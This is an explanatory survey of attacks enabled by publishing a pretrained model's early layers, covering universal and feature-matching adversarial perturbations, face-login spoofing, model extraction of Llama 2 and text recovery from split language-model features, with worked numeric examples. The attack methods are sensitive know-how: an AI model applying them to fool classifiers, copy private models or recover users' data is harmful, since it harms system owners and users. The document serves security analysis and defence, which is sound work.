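# Security risks of releasing the early layers of pretrained models as public feature extractors

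## Public early layers and what an attacker knows

A pretrained model is a neural network that a developer has trained on a large, general dataset so that other people can adapt it to their own tasks. The network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. The last layer produces the answer, such as a label for an image or the next word of a text. A developer who does not want to release the whole model can publish only the first few layers. Anyone can then run those layers on their own data and build something with the output numbers, which researchers call features. The later layers, which the developer has often fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular purpose, stay private.

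The published early layers serve as a feature extractor, or encoder. Publishing them also gives everyone, including attackers, a copy of the first part of any system built on them. How much this helps an attacker depends mostly on how many layers are published and what else the attacker can find out.

### How a network turns an image into features

The first layer of a typical image network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. For example, a 3-by-3 filter might have −1 in each cell of its left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the brightness of the pixel under it, on a scale from 0 to 255, and adds up the results. On an even grey patch with brightness 120, the sum is 0. On a patch with brightness 50 on the left and 200 on the right, it is 3 × (200 − 50) = 450. This filter responds almost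 only to vertical edges. The next layer combines many such responses into corners and textures, and later layers combine those into shapes and objects.

Training produces much the same first-layer filters almost regardless of the task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) remarked in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that edge filters and colour blobs are so common in first layers that their absence makes people suspect a bug. To measure how far this generality extends into later layers, they split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two random halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them (kept their weights fixed), added new layers on top and trained those on the other half of the data. Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly, layer three lost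 a little accuracy, and layers four to seven lost more. Part of the loss came from breaking up neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other during the original training, rather than from the features being less general. The new upper layers could not relearn that fit.

That network was small by today's standards, and its layer numbers do not carry over to modern ones, but people still design around the pattern. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a private-inference system with a public encoder and a small encrypted predictor, takes features from several depths of a frozen network because the early layers keep local detail that deeper layers discard. In a language model, the lowest layer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, and a stack of further blocks processes the vectors. The model has no edges to detect, but a developer can cut that stack in the same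 way.

### The model as g(h(x))

The public layers, h, are the first k layers of the network, where k is the split point. They turn an input x into a list of features, h(x). The private layers are g, so the whole model is g(h(x)).

The private layers g may belong to the original developer, who keeps the rest of the large model private after releasing h. They may also belong to someone who downloads h and builds a downstream model by training new private layers on top of it for a task such as sorting X-rays. A downstream model's g is usually much smaller than the original developer's, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to copy it.

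Breier, Jap and colleagues (2020), in *SNIFF*, list three ways of building a downstream model from a network with n layers:

- Freeze everything except the last layer, so that k = n − 1. Training is cheap, and the method suits a task close to the original one.
- Freeze the first k layers, with a smaller k, and train the rest. This needs more data and allows the new task to differ more.
- Fine-tune everything. The public weights are then only a starting point, and the deployed early layers differ from h by some amount of parameter drift.

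Someone who has only the early layers of a large model will probably use the middle option, since one new layer cannot do much with features as simple as edges. Breier and colleagues point out that in both frozen cases, an attacker can compute the exact values that enter the private layers for any input. After full fine-tuning, the attacker no longer knows these values exactly but can perhaps still approximate them. Rezaei and Liu (2019) noted in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* that ordinary retraining leaves the feature extractor close to the public original.

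### What a small change to an image can do

The filter outputs 0 on the even grey patch. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, which a viewer would hardly notice, they can lower the left column from 120 to 112 and raise the right one to 128. This raises the filter's output to 3 × 16 = 48, about a tenth of its response to the strong edge. A network has many filters and layers, and an attacker who knows the weights can choose all the changes so that their effects add up instead of cancelling.

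A change of this kind is called an adversarial perturbation, written δ. No pixel may change by more than the perturbation budget ε, which is 8 here. Rezaei and Liu give the standard example, in which a road-sign classifier misclassifies a stop sign that has an imperceptible perturbation.

To find a good δ, attackers normally follow the gradient of the loss L, a number that measures how far the model's answer is from the correct label y. With z = h(x), the chain rule splits that gradient into two factors:

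∇ₓL = J_h(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(g(z), y)

J_h(x) lists how strongly each feature changes with each pixel, and anyone who has the weights of h can compute it. The other factor, the direction in which moving the features makes the answer worse, depends on g. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about partly exposed networks in general, noting that an attacker can compute the loss only if the last layer is exposed.

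An attacker with only the early layers has only part of what is needed to compute the gradient of the loss. There are two obvious ways around this. The attacker can ignore the loss and choose a perturbation δ that pushes h(x + δ) as far as possible from h(x) or towards the features of another image. Or the attacker can train a surrogate, a stand-in for the target model, and use its gradient, hoping that the resulting perturbation also works on the target.

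### How early layers become known

Most of the evidence on attacks comes from fully open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines open models as those whose weights are widely available, and cites Meta's March 2023 release of LLaMA 1 as a sign that restrictions on who may use the weights are hard to enforce. Limiting early layers to certain users would presumably be hard to enforce too. When a downstream developer builds on an open model, the attacker often does not need to know which one. According to *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), developers typically start from one of a few standard networks and replace only its top layers, so trying a handful of candidates may be enough.

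Attack results from fully open models apply only partly to a release of early layers. With an open model, the attacker usually knows every layer except the last one or two, and the deepest features they know are already close to the model's final output. The success of an attack that imitates those features is therefore weak evidence about the risk of a release that stops at layer six.

Some systems expose only part of a model by design. In *A Split-and-Privatize Framework for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, a proposal from ByteDance, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2023) have a vendor send the bottom layers of a language model to a customer and keep the top layers. The customer runs private text through the bottom layers, adds noise to the features and sends them back. If the customer holds only the embedding layer, the vendor can recover the text by looking up the nearest word vectors. A larger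 k makes recovery harder but exposes more of the vendor's weights. A hostile customer would hold the same layers that everyone holds after a public release. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, study a related arrangement in which a vendor installs a language model on the customer's machines and locks some of its layers inside secure hardware. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (2024) examines a split that fits the g(h(x)) picture less well, because the client holds the bottom and top of the model and the server holds the middle.

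Early layers can also leak. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes attempts to read a network's weights from the power consumption of the chip that runs it. On ResNet-18, a common image network, 200,000 recordings were enough to recover the first layers with high accuracy, but the method broke down at a later layer. The researchers kept the recovered layers, reset the others and trained the result as a surrogate for the original. It needed less training data than a surrogate built from scratch, and its adversarial examples fooled the original more often. The advantage shrank as the researchers had to train more layers themselves. According to *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025), recovering all the weights of a billion-parameter model was still impractical, but partial recovery could enable targeted attacks.

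### What else the attacker knows

Security researchers call an attacker who knows everything about a model white-box, and one who can only send it inputs and see its outputs black-box. Public early layers put the attacker in between, in what Mazzone and colleagues call the gray-box setting. The early layers, h, are one of four things an attacker might know, and published attacks differ widely in how much of the other three they assume the attacker knows.

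| Knowledge | After an early-layers-only release | What the attacker can do with it | What researchers have assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of h | Yes: exact if the target's builder froze them, approximate otherwise | Compute the features of any input, and how each pixel moves them, without contacting the target | Rezaei and Liu: the attacker has the whole original model, hence a deeper h |
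| Architecture of g | Not from the release itself, though often easy to guess | Build a surrogate of the right shape | Huang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues: known |
| Query access | Depends on the service | Test perturbations; collect answers to train a surrogate on | Wei and colleagues: class probabilities. Huang and colleagues: answers, plus the vectors that leave the hidden layers |
| Task data | No | Train a surrogate on realistic inputs; choose an image to imitate | Huang and colleagues: about 51,000 general questions and instructions. One attack that Rezaei and Liu review: no sample of the target class |

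If users with query access run the public encoder h on their own machines and submit the features, a cheating user could submit a feature vector that no real image would produce. Wei and colleagues assume this does not happen, so their results cover only attackers who pass genuine inputs through h.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker's easiest aim is to cause any wrong answer (g(h(x + δ)) ≠ y). A harder aim is to force a particular answer y*, such as another person's name from a face-recognition system (g(h(x + δ)) = y*). Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model*, call these non-target and target attacks. Papers report both as an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that give the result the attacker wants. Rates for the two kinds of attack are not comparable, because only one of the many possible wrong answers counts as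 a success in a target attack.

In model extraction, the attacker instead aims to copy the private layers, g, or build something that behaves like them, either to avoid paying for the service or to prepare other attacks. Rezaei and Liu observed that a public feature extractor makes this easier, because the attacker only has to find the parameters of g. How much easier depends on k. Extraction is a modest task when only one small layer is private, but not when most of a large language model is.

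The attacker's last aim is to learn about either the training data or users' data. Mazzone and colleagues found that, in small networks, attacks that test whether a given record was in the training set rely on the later layers, while attacks that reconstruct training examples rely heavily on the first ones. To recover a user's data, the attacker also needs the features that h computed from that user's input. The public weights can then be very useful. In *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), an attack on the features of GPT-2, split at depth six with public layers and no defence, recovered about 63% of the tokens in Wikipedia text.

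### Evidence on early-layers-only releases

Nobody appears to have published an attack on a large model whose developer deliberately released only the early layers. The closest is a baseline in a study by Huang and colleagues, published in final form in November 2025. Using Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, they varied which layers an attacker could read. The attacker filled the hidden layers with random weights of the right shape and trained the whole model on the original's answers. The researchers then divided the copy's score on each of sixteen benchmarks by the original's and averaged the results.

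On the 70-billion-parameter model, hiding only the last layer let the copy reach 77.9% of the original's performance. It reached 21.8% when only the first six of 80 layers were exposed, and 22.8% when everything was hidden. Even these low figures overstate the copy's ability, because it scored almost nothing on mathematics and code and got most of its points on multiple-choice tests, where guessing can earn points. Exposing six layers made no useful difference on the 7-billion-parameter version either, although they are nearly a fifth of its layers (24.4% with six exposed, 25.9% with everything hidden).

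This is decent evidence that a few early layers do not help much in copying a large language model. However, the system that exposed six layers also added random noise to its outputs, while the fully hidden one did not, so the noise may have masked a small benefit. Huang and colleagues also did not test adversarial perturbations. In the power-analysis experiments on small image networks, recovered early layers did make a surrogate easier to build and its adversarial examples more effective. The most likely reason for the difference is that those surrogates came within about one percentage point of the target's accuracy, while the Llama copies never became competent. An attacker who attacks the features of h directly does not need a competent copy, but no one has tried that attack on a large model with only its early layers public.

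## Causing errors with only the public layers

An attacker who has only h cannot compute the part of the gradient that depends on the private layers g, but can often cause errors without it. The private layers were trained only on the features that ordinary images produce, so features far from these tend to lead to a wrong answer, whatever the task. The attacker can therefore pick a goal that depends on h alone, such as making the features as large as possible, and follow its gradient. This requires no labels, queries or knowledge of the downstream task.

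### A worked example

Suppose a filter has the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and pixel brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). On four neighbouring pixels with brightness 0.55, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.45, the filter's response is 0.55 − 0.50 + 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.1. Suppose also that the perturbation budget lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.05, which is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. The attacker raises the two pixels under the positive weights by 0.05 and lowers the other two by 0.05. Each change adds 0.05 to the response, which rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

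The shift of 0.2 is the same for every image. The filter only multiplies and adds, so w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ, and the second term does not contain x. An attacker can therefore compute δ once and add it to any image, which makes δ a universal perturbation.

Uncoordinated changes of the same size have much less effect. If the attacker brightens all four pixels by 0.05, the changes cancel and the response stays at 0.1. Random changes of plus or minus 0.05 typically move it by about 0.1. The gap grows with filter size. A 3-by-3 filter that covers three colour channels has 27 weights. If each weight is 1 or −1, coordinated changes of 0.05 shift the response by 1.35, while random ones typically shift it by about 0.26.

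The effect on the final label depends on the later layers. Suppose a unit in the second layer doubles the response, subtracts 0.3 and outputs 0 if the result is negative, as units in many networks do. On the clean image the unit computes 0.2 − 0.3 and outputs 0. On the attacked image it computes 0.6 − 0.3 and outputs 0.3. If a private layer gives "cat" a score of 0.5 and "dog" a score of 0.4 plus this output, the attack changes the label from cat to dog (0.7 against 0.5) without the attacker needing to know that the system sorts cats from dogs.

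The shift can also fail to change the answer. If the second-layer unit subtracted 0.7, it would output 0 in both cases. If the private layer subtracted the unit's output from the dog score instead of adding it, the answer would stay "cat". An attacker who cannot see g has no control over whether shifting any single feature changes the answer, and so relies on shifting many features at once.

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the shift cannot vanish in the simplest kind of next layer, which multiplies the features by a matrix W, if W's smallest singular value, σ_min, is above zero. This value is the factor by which W scales the direction it shrinks most, so a change of size Δ in the features becomes a change of at least σ_min·Δ in the layer's output. If σ_min is 0.5, a change of size 2 comes out no smaller than 1. The bound covers only one linear layer, so it doesn't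 account for the cut-off at zero in the example or establish whether the final answer changes.

### The Low-Level Layer Lifting Attack

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this idea into a practical method, the Low-Level Layer Lifting Attack (L4A). In the notation used so far, the attacker looks for one perturbation that solves

maximise over δ: the average over images x of ‖h(x + δ)‖², with no pixel changed by more than 0.05

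Here h stops after layer k, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the features. The images come from ImageNet, which the original developer also used for pretraining. The gradient of this objective for one image is 2·J_h(x + δ)ᵀ·h(x + δ). It has the same form as the gradient of the loss, except that the features replace the unknown ∇_z L.

Squaring makes the attack favour features that are already strong. Raising one filter's response from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 0.08 to the objective, while raising another's from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.16. The computation is simple. Each step computes the gradient on a batch of 16 images, moves δ slightly along it, and cuts off anything that exceeds the budget. This repeats up to 60,000 times.

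Ban and Dong set k to 1 by default because the lowest layer worked best. They divided each network into five blocks and attacked each block separately. Attacking the middle blocks caused the most errors on ImageNet itself, but attacking the first block caused the most after the network had been fine-tuned for a new task. They attributed this to early layers changing least during fine-tuning. Adding the third, fourth and fifth blocks to the objective did not help. On a ResNet50, the average error under attack was 72.64% without them and 62.44% when they dominated the objective. "Layer one" in these experiments means the first of the five blocks, which can contain more than one set of filters. In the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and passes them through a stack of transformer blocks, it is the first of twelve blocks.

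One variant adds the squared features of the second layer to those of the first. The other adds images of random noise to the training images, because photographs for a new task may be brighter or have less contrast than those in ImageNet. For each noise image, the attacker draws an average brightness between 0.4 and 0.6 and a spread between 0.05 and 0.1. On a ResNet101, a deeper relative of ResNet50, this varied noise gave an average error of 72.20%, compared with 68.39% for noise with ImageNet's brightness and contrast. Using noise without any photographs lowered the error by only about 1.5 percentage points, so an attacker needs almost no photographs to make the perturbation.

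### How well it works

Ban and Dong downloaded pretrained networks, made one perturbation for each network, and tested it on copies fine-tuned for ten image-classification tasks. Their "attack success rate" is the total error on the test set with the perturbation added, so it includes images that the model would have got wrong anyway. The table therefore also gives the error on clean images. Its results are for a ResNet101 pretrained without labels using SimCLRv2. The last column shows the older attack with the best average among those they compared. That attack uses class scores, so it needs the whole network.

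| Task | Clean error (%) | Error under L4A with noise (%) | Added by L4A (points) | Error under best older attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 10.20 | 94.24 | 84.04 | 94.12 |
| Pets | 9.40 | 94.99 | 85.59 | 66.66 |
| Food | 12.10 | 78.28 | 66.18 | 61.30 |
| Textures (DTD) | 28.99 | 77.23 | 48.24 | 72.55 |
| Aircraft (FGVC) | 22.96 | 92.92 | 69.96 | 70.34 |
| Birds (CUB) | 21.22 | 91.77 | 70.55 | 82.72 |
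| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.60 | 11.40 | 8.80 | 13.88 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 2.15 | 14.60 | 12.45 | 61.65 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 15.19 | 76.50 | 61.31 | 20.04 |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 2.67 | 90.05 | 87.38 | 50.13 |
| Average | 12.75 | 72.20 | 59.45 | 59.34 |

On average, the perturbation adds about 59 points of error, and a perturbation computed from the first layer causes about 13 points more error than one that uses the whole network. Nearly all of the added error comes from how the changes are coordinated between pixels. When Ban and Dong brightened every pixel by the full 0.05, the average error was 12.97%, barely above the clean error.

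Results vary widely around the average. The model gets almost every Pets image wrong but still reads nearly nine in ten SVHN house numbers correctly. The subject of the task does not predict the outcome. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain mostly the same kinds of object, yet the perturbation ruins the STL-10 classifier and does only modest damage to the CIFAR-10 one. Image size does not explain the difference either, since CIFAR-100 images are as small as those in CIFAR-10 and its classifier fails badly. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) cites Ban and Dong among attacks that affect any downstream model built on an encoder, but the effect on the SVHN classifier is weak.

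The figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Ban and Dong tested each perturbation after 1,000, 5,000, 30,000 and 60,000 steps and reported the best result, but a real attacker who cannot test on the target would not know which to choose. They also ran each experiment only once. The main table lists the two-layer variant's average on this network as 67.10%, but the ten results in that row average 71.90%, the same figure as in the appendix. This higher average is very close to the noise variant's.

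The pretraining method seems to matter as much as the network's architecture. On three ResNet50s, the noise variant caused an average error of 59.74% after pretraining with MoCo (another method without labels), 77.80% with SimCLRv2 and 93.61% with CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. The older attacks also caused up to 89.06% error on the CLIP network. The ViT, pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, reached 95.30%, although it was slightly more accurate than the ResNets on clean images. All of these models had ordinary fine-tuning, and L4A did far worse against a model fine-tuned on adversarial examples.

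### Why the perturbation carries over

Ban and Dong looked at the features of a model fine-tuned to recognise cars. On a clean image, the model responded to useful details such as tyres and lamps. Adding the perturbation raised responses everywhere, which hid these details. In the cat-and-dog example, this would be like switching on so many second-layer units that the useful ones no longer stand out.

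They attribute the transfer to new tasks to "gradient alignment", the average similarity between the gradients an attack computes for different images. A value of 1 means the gradients all point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. On the ResNet101, L4A has an alignment of 0.61, while the two older attacks that use class scores are below 0.002. This fits the filter example, in which the best δ is the same for every picture. It also fits L4A doing worse than those two attacks on ImageNet (37% error against 88% and 95%) but better on the new tasks.

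Gradient alignment is not very convincing as a general explanation, though. Of the older attacks, the one with the lowest alignment worked best on the new tasks. On the ViT, L4A's alignment was 0.139, barely above the 0.128 of an attack that reached only 53% error. The simpler explanation, that the first layer changes little during fine-tuning, does not depend on these numbers.

### How much of this applies to an early-layers-only release

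Ban and Dong had the full weights of every network they attacked, but an attacker needs to run only the first layer to compute the basic objective or the noise variant, and only the first two layers for the two-layer variant. Someone who downloaded a release of the first six layers could therefore compute the same perturbations. Of all the attacks on open models, this one's results should carry over best to a release of early layers.

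Ban and Dong's experiments still differ from an attack on released early layers in two ways. First, Ban and Dong tuned settings such as the noise's brightness range and weight by checking which worked best. An attacker with only the early layers would have to borrow those settings or build a practice target on top of h. Second, the victims' private layers started from the original pretrained weights, whereas someone who builds on released early layers has to train the private layers from scratch. If they freeze h, the perturbation changes its features exactly as the attacker computed, but nobody has measured how often newly trained layers then give a wrong answer. Even without the release, an attacker might have some success with shallow layers they trained themselves, because first-layer filters are very similar across networks.

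### Attacks that use the whole feature extractor

Other attacks that use neither labels nor the private layers rely on the feature extractor's final output, so they need a much deeper h. *Headless Horseman* (Abdelkader, Curry et al., 2020) studies attackers who know everything except the "head", the final layer that turns features into labels.

They first tested how much the head matters. Their attacker had the victim's training data and a surrogate network, but ignored the surrogate's head. Instead, the attacker averaged the features of each class and pushed an image's features away from its own class's average and towards the others. With a budget of 8/255, this lowered the accuracy of a separately trained victim on CIFAR-10 to 10.57%, compared with 11.01% for an ordinary attack that used the surrogate's head. With a budget of 4/255, the ordinary attack was slightly better (35.24% against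 37.64%). The attack is therefore about as effective without the head, at least when the attacker knows the task.

In the second experiment, the attacker knew nothing about the task, not even the number of classes. The victim was a frozen ImageNet network with a new last layer for CIFAR-10. The attacker ran each image through the original ImageNet classifier, picked one of the classes it ranked highly, and changed the image to look more like that class. This changes the features passed to the victim's last layer, even though the ImageNet label is irrelevant to the victim's task. The victim's error rose from 22.10% to 66.19%.

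Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%, so about half of the increase occurred without an attack. This victim model was unusually fragile. The attack also used the ImageNet head, which an attacker with only the early layers would not have. Unlike L4A, the attack computes a new perturbation for each image.

Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, found that increasing a single feature can be enough to cause errors. They picked a random neuron in a public ImageNet network and looked for a universal perturbation that would drive its output to a chosen value. They then added the perturbation to aerial photographs and tested it on models that sort the photographs into classes such as harbours, forests and runways. They had built these models by retraining only the last layer or last few layers of the public network.

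With a perturbation budget of 16/255, accuracy fell by an average of 63.01 points on the UCM photographs and 69.74 points on the AID photographs. On UCM, a ResNet50 fell from 94.48% to 20.91%, while VGG11, an older design, fell only to 50.18%. Attacking twelve neurons together increased the average drops to 75.96 and 80.00 points. Choosing the twelve carefully lowered accuracy by only a few points more than choosing them at random.

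In a test on one neuron of the ResNet50, the attack was most effective when it aimed for ten standard deviations above the neuron's usual value, which left the victim with 5.33% accuracy. Pushing the neuron much harder, to thousands of times its usual value, was less effective and left accuracy at 18.38%.

The ResNet50 neurons that Bai and colleagues show are among the extractor's 2,048 final outputs, so an attacker needs every layer of the extractor to target them. Single-neuron perturbations also lowered accuracy on UCM by an average of 27 to 44 points in models with different architectures, which shared no weights with the public network, so some of the damage doesn't depend on shared layers. Bai and colleagues report no random-noise comparison at this fairly large perturbation budget, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage random noise alone would cause.

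### Current vision encoders

A vision-language model answers questions about images or describes them. It usually consists of a vision encoder, which turns the image into features, and a language model that takes them as input. Here, the encoder is h and the language model is most of g. Many such models share the same few open encoders, and since 2025 several research groups have attacked the encoder alone.

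Mei and colleagues attacked ViT-L/14, a CLIP encoder that several open models use. For each image, they searched for the perturbation that most changed the direction of the encoder's features, without running the language model. Caption quality fell by 94.5% on CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches ones that people wrote. They limited perturbations to 2/255 and 4/255 (about 0.008 and 0.016), compared with the 0.05 that Ban and Dong used. A perturbation tailored to one image can be much smaller than one that has to work on every image.

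An attack's effect also depends on which features it changes. The encoder produces one summary vector for the image and one vector for each patch, and the language model normally takes the patch vectors as input. Mei and colleagues calculate that with 256 patches, an attack aimed at the summary has at most about a fifth of the effect of an equally strong one aimed at the patches. If h is published, the attacker knows which features the private layers use.

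Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, used a similar method on encoders such as DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels. They first subtracted the average feature vector, because some encoders' features all point in roughly the same direction and would otherwise look alike however much the attacker changed them. The attack on the features caused wrong labels without using any knowledge of the classifier. An attack made for one task was the strongest on that task but did not carry over well to others.

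*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) likewise presents an attack that needs access only to the encoder and changes the descriptions that the full model writes. According to the paper, an attacker can prepare the attack images on an open model and use them against any system with the same encoder.

All of these attackers had the complete encoder, so the results apply directly to a developer who publishes a whole encoder and keeps the language model private, but less to a release of a few layers. *VIP* (2025), which uses perturbations to keep vision-language models from reading protected parts of an image, comes closest to testing how depth affects the attack. It gradually included more of the encoder's layers in the objective. Adding layers could help at first, but past a certain depth the attack became drastically worse. In BLIP2-T5's encoder, the attack could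 manipulate what individual patches conveyed up to layer 24, after which the features became more global and abstract. This kind of attack therefore does not need the deepest layers, but 24 layers is still far more than the single block that L4A needs.

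## Forcing a chosen output by matching internal features

L4A makes a model give wrong answers, but the attacker can't control which ones. To get a particular answer, an attacker usually picks a target image t that already gets that answer. The attacker then changes a source image x into x′, which still looks like x to a person but has almost the same features as t at the split point.

### Why the private layers cannot tell the images apart

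The private layers g receive only the features that the public layers h produce. If h(x′) = h(t), then g(h(x′)) = g(h(t)), whatever the weights, size or training data of g.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the public layers output their sum, h(x) = x₁ + x₂. The target image t = (0.5, 0.4) has the feature 0.9, and the source image x = (0.2, 0.6) has the feature 0.8. The attacker raises the second pixel of x by 0.1 to get x′ = (0.2, 0.7), which also has the feature 0.9. The private layers must therefore give x′ the same label as t, even if that label is wrong. The attacker doesn't need to know how they compute the label.

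This works only if everything that reaches the private layers passes through h. Many networks have shortcut connections that skip layers, so a split in the wrong place would let some information bypass h. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) points out that the argument still holds for such networks if the split falls between blocks, because each block takes its input only from the block before it.

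In practice the match is rarely exact, and whether a near match is enough depends on how sharply g responds. Let m be the margin by which t's label beats the runner-up, and L the fastest rate at which any such margin can change as the features move. The label is certain to stay the same if

L · ‖h(x′) − h(t)‖ < m

Suppose the attacker aims for a feature of 0.9 and reaches 0.88, a miss of 0.02. If L is 10 and m is 0.5, any miss below 0.05 is harmless, so the attack works. If L is 100 and m is 1, only misses below 0.01 are sure to be harmless, so the attack may fail. An attacker who has only h knows neither L nor m. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* that features close enough at one layer will probably stay close through the rest, even if a developer has retrained those layers. This is more likely to hold with one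 private layer than with dozens, since each layer can enlarge the miss.

### The attack on downstream models

*Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) introduced the technique. They tested it on Caffenet, an early ImageNet network, changing each pixel by at most 10 of the 255 brightness steps. When they matched features near the output, 95 of 100 randomly paired images took the target image's label and none kept its original label. That test used the network's original upper layers. Wang and colleagues asked whether the method also works when someone else has trained new upper layers that the attacker cannot see.

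Their attacker solves

minimise over x′: ‖h(x′) − h(t)‖, with d(x′, x) < P

Here d is DSSIM, which uses brightness, contrast and local patterns to measure how different two images look to people. It ranges from 0, for identical images, to at most 1, so the budget P is not comparable with the per-pixel limits used so far. For face images, Wang and colleagues chose P = 0.003 because they could not see the changes. Each image pair took 2,000 optimisation steps, about two minutes on one graphics card, and the attacker did not need to query the target while making the image.

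They built four downstream models, training each with the method that gave it the highest accuracy. In the table, a forced label means the target model gave x′ the label of t, measured over 1,000 random pairs. For the last column, the attacker tried five target images per source image and kept the closest match, and any wrong label counted as a success.

| Task | Public network | Layers kept frozen | Forced label (%) | Any wrong label (%) |
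|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (65 people) | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6 | 100 |
| Irises (1,000 people) | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9 | 100 |
| Traffic signs (43 types) | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7 | 95.35 |
| Flowers (102 types) | ResNet50 | 0 of 50 | 1.1 | 37.25 |

The attack almost always succeeded when only the last layer was new, but it rarely forced the chosen label after full fine-tuning. However, the rows differ in task, network and perturbation budget as well as training method. For traffic signs, the paper gives the budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.005 in another, with the same success rates. The 100% for irises in the last column is also less impressive than it looks, because that model was so sensitive to noise that almost any perturbation made it fail.

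Matching internal features worked better against the downstream models than fooling the public network did. When Wang and colleagues used a standard attack to change the label the public network assigned, fewer than 0.3% of the resulting images fooled any of the four downstream models.

To find an unknown split point, Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker start at the deepest public layer, try a few image pairs at each layer and compare the success rates. On the traffic-sign model, the success rate peaked at layer ten, the last frozen layer. Features at earlier layers were harder to match, and the retrained later layers differed from the public ones. When only the early layers are released, the search is shorter because the attacker can't try anything deeper than the last published layer.

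Wang and colleagues also followed the tutorials of three popular training services and libraries, attacking only models they had built themselves. On a five-class flower model made with Google Cloud ML's default settings, the attack forced the chosen label 96.5% of the time. The rate was 99.4% on a 102-class flower model made with Microsoft's CNTK, but they had retrained only the last layer instead of using the tutorial's default, full fine-tuning. On PyTorch's tutorial model, the rate was 88.0%, but that model only distinguishes ants from bees, so any wrong answer is also the chosen one. Full fine-tuning lowered the rate only to 87.4%, probably because the tutorial's short training at a low learning rate hardly changed the weights.

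### Triggering a class without a target image

*A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) presents an attack on face and voice logins that doesn't require a picture or recording of any enrolled user. It sets no limit on how much the input may change, so it suits a system that nobody is watching.

The attack assumes that the private part is a single layer that scores each class with a weighted sum of the features. The attacker searches for an input that drives one feature to 1,000 and all the others to zero or below. Each class's score is then roughly 1,000 times its weight for that feature. If the weights for two people are 0.02 and 0.01, their scores are 20 and 10. The softmax function, which depends exponentially on the difference between scores, converts these to probabilities, and the model reports the first person with 99.995% confidence. The attacker does not know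 the weights, but one class nearly always has the largest weight for a given feature. If one feature does not produce the wanted result, the attacker tries another of the 4,096.

Rezaei and Liu trained new last layers on VGG-Face to recognise between five and twenty people. With five people, 87.82% of the crafted images were classified as one of them with at least 99% confidence, and with twenty people 79.16% were. Only 12.60% of photographs of strangers were classified with that confidence. An attacker's first crafted image is therefore usually accepted, but the attacker can't choose which person it is matched to. It took about 48 images on average to match all five people at least once, and 413 to match all twenty. When some people had far more training photographs than others, matching all twenty took 2,836 images, because the model rarely predicted those with few photographs. In a speech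 model pretrained on spoken digits and retrained on five voice commands, 98.21% of crafted inputs were classified as a command with at least 99% confidence.

Simple changes to the private layers did not stop the attack. An extra "unknown" class, trained on other people's faces, rejected all photographs of strangers but failed to reject 78.24% of the crafted images. With three new layers instead of one, the success rate for five people was 85.67%, although triggering all five then took about 257 images.

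The attack depends heavily on abnormally large feature values. For ordinary faces, the largest feature averaged about 24 and never exceeded 48. When Rezaei and Liu limited the crafted feature to 50, the attack almost stopped working. In the example above, this limit would reduce the scores to 1 and 0.5 and the model's confidence to 62%. The reported success rate was 0.0007% with a limit of 50 and 0.27% with a limit of 200. However, the attack used one image for each of 4,096 features, so even a single success would be 0.02%, and the reported figures may be fractions printed as percentages (0.07% and 27%). If so, the attack would still be a serious problem with a limit of 200. Such a limit should help less against feature matching, since Sabour and colleagues found that matched features closely resemble those of natural images.

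### Why depth matters

In the two-pixel example, the attacker succeeds because h keeps the total brightness but discards how it is divided between the two pixels. Suppose h also outputs the difference, x₁ − x₂. This is 0.1 for t and −0.5 for x′, so the private layers can now distinguish the two images. Only t has a sum of 0.9 and a difference of 0.1, so an attacker who wants to match t's features exactly has to copy the entire image.

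For a layer that only multiplies and adds, h(x) = Wx, the smallest change that gives an exact match is

δ = W⁺W(t − x)

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. This is the part of the difference between the two images that the layer can detect. With the sum alone, t − x is (0.3, −0.2), but the detectable part is only (0.05, 0.05). With both features it is the whole of (0.3, −0.2). The more detail h keeps, the more of the target image the attacker has to copy, and the sooner a person would notice.

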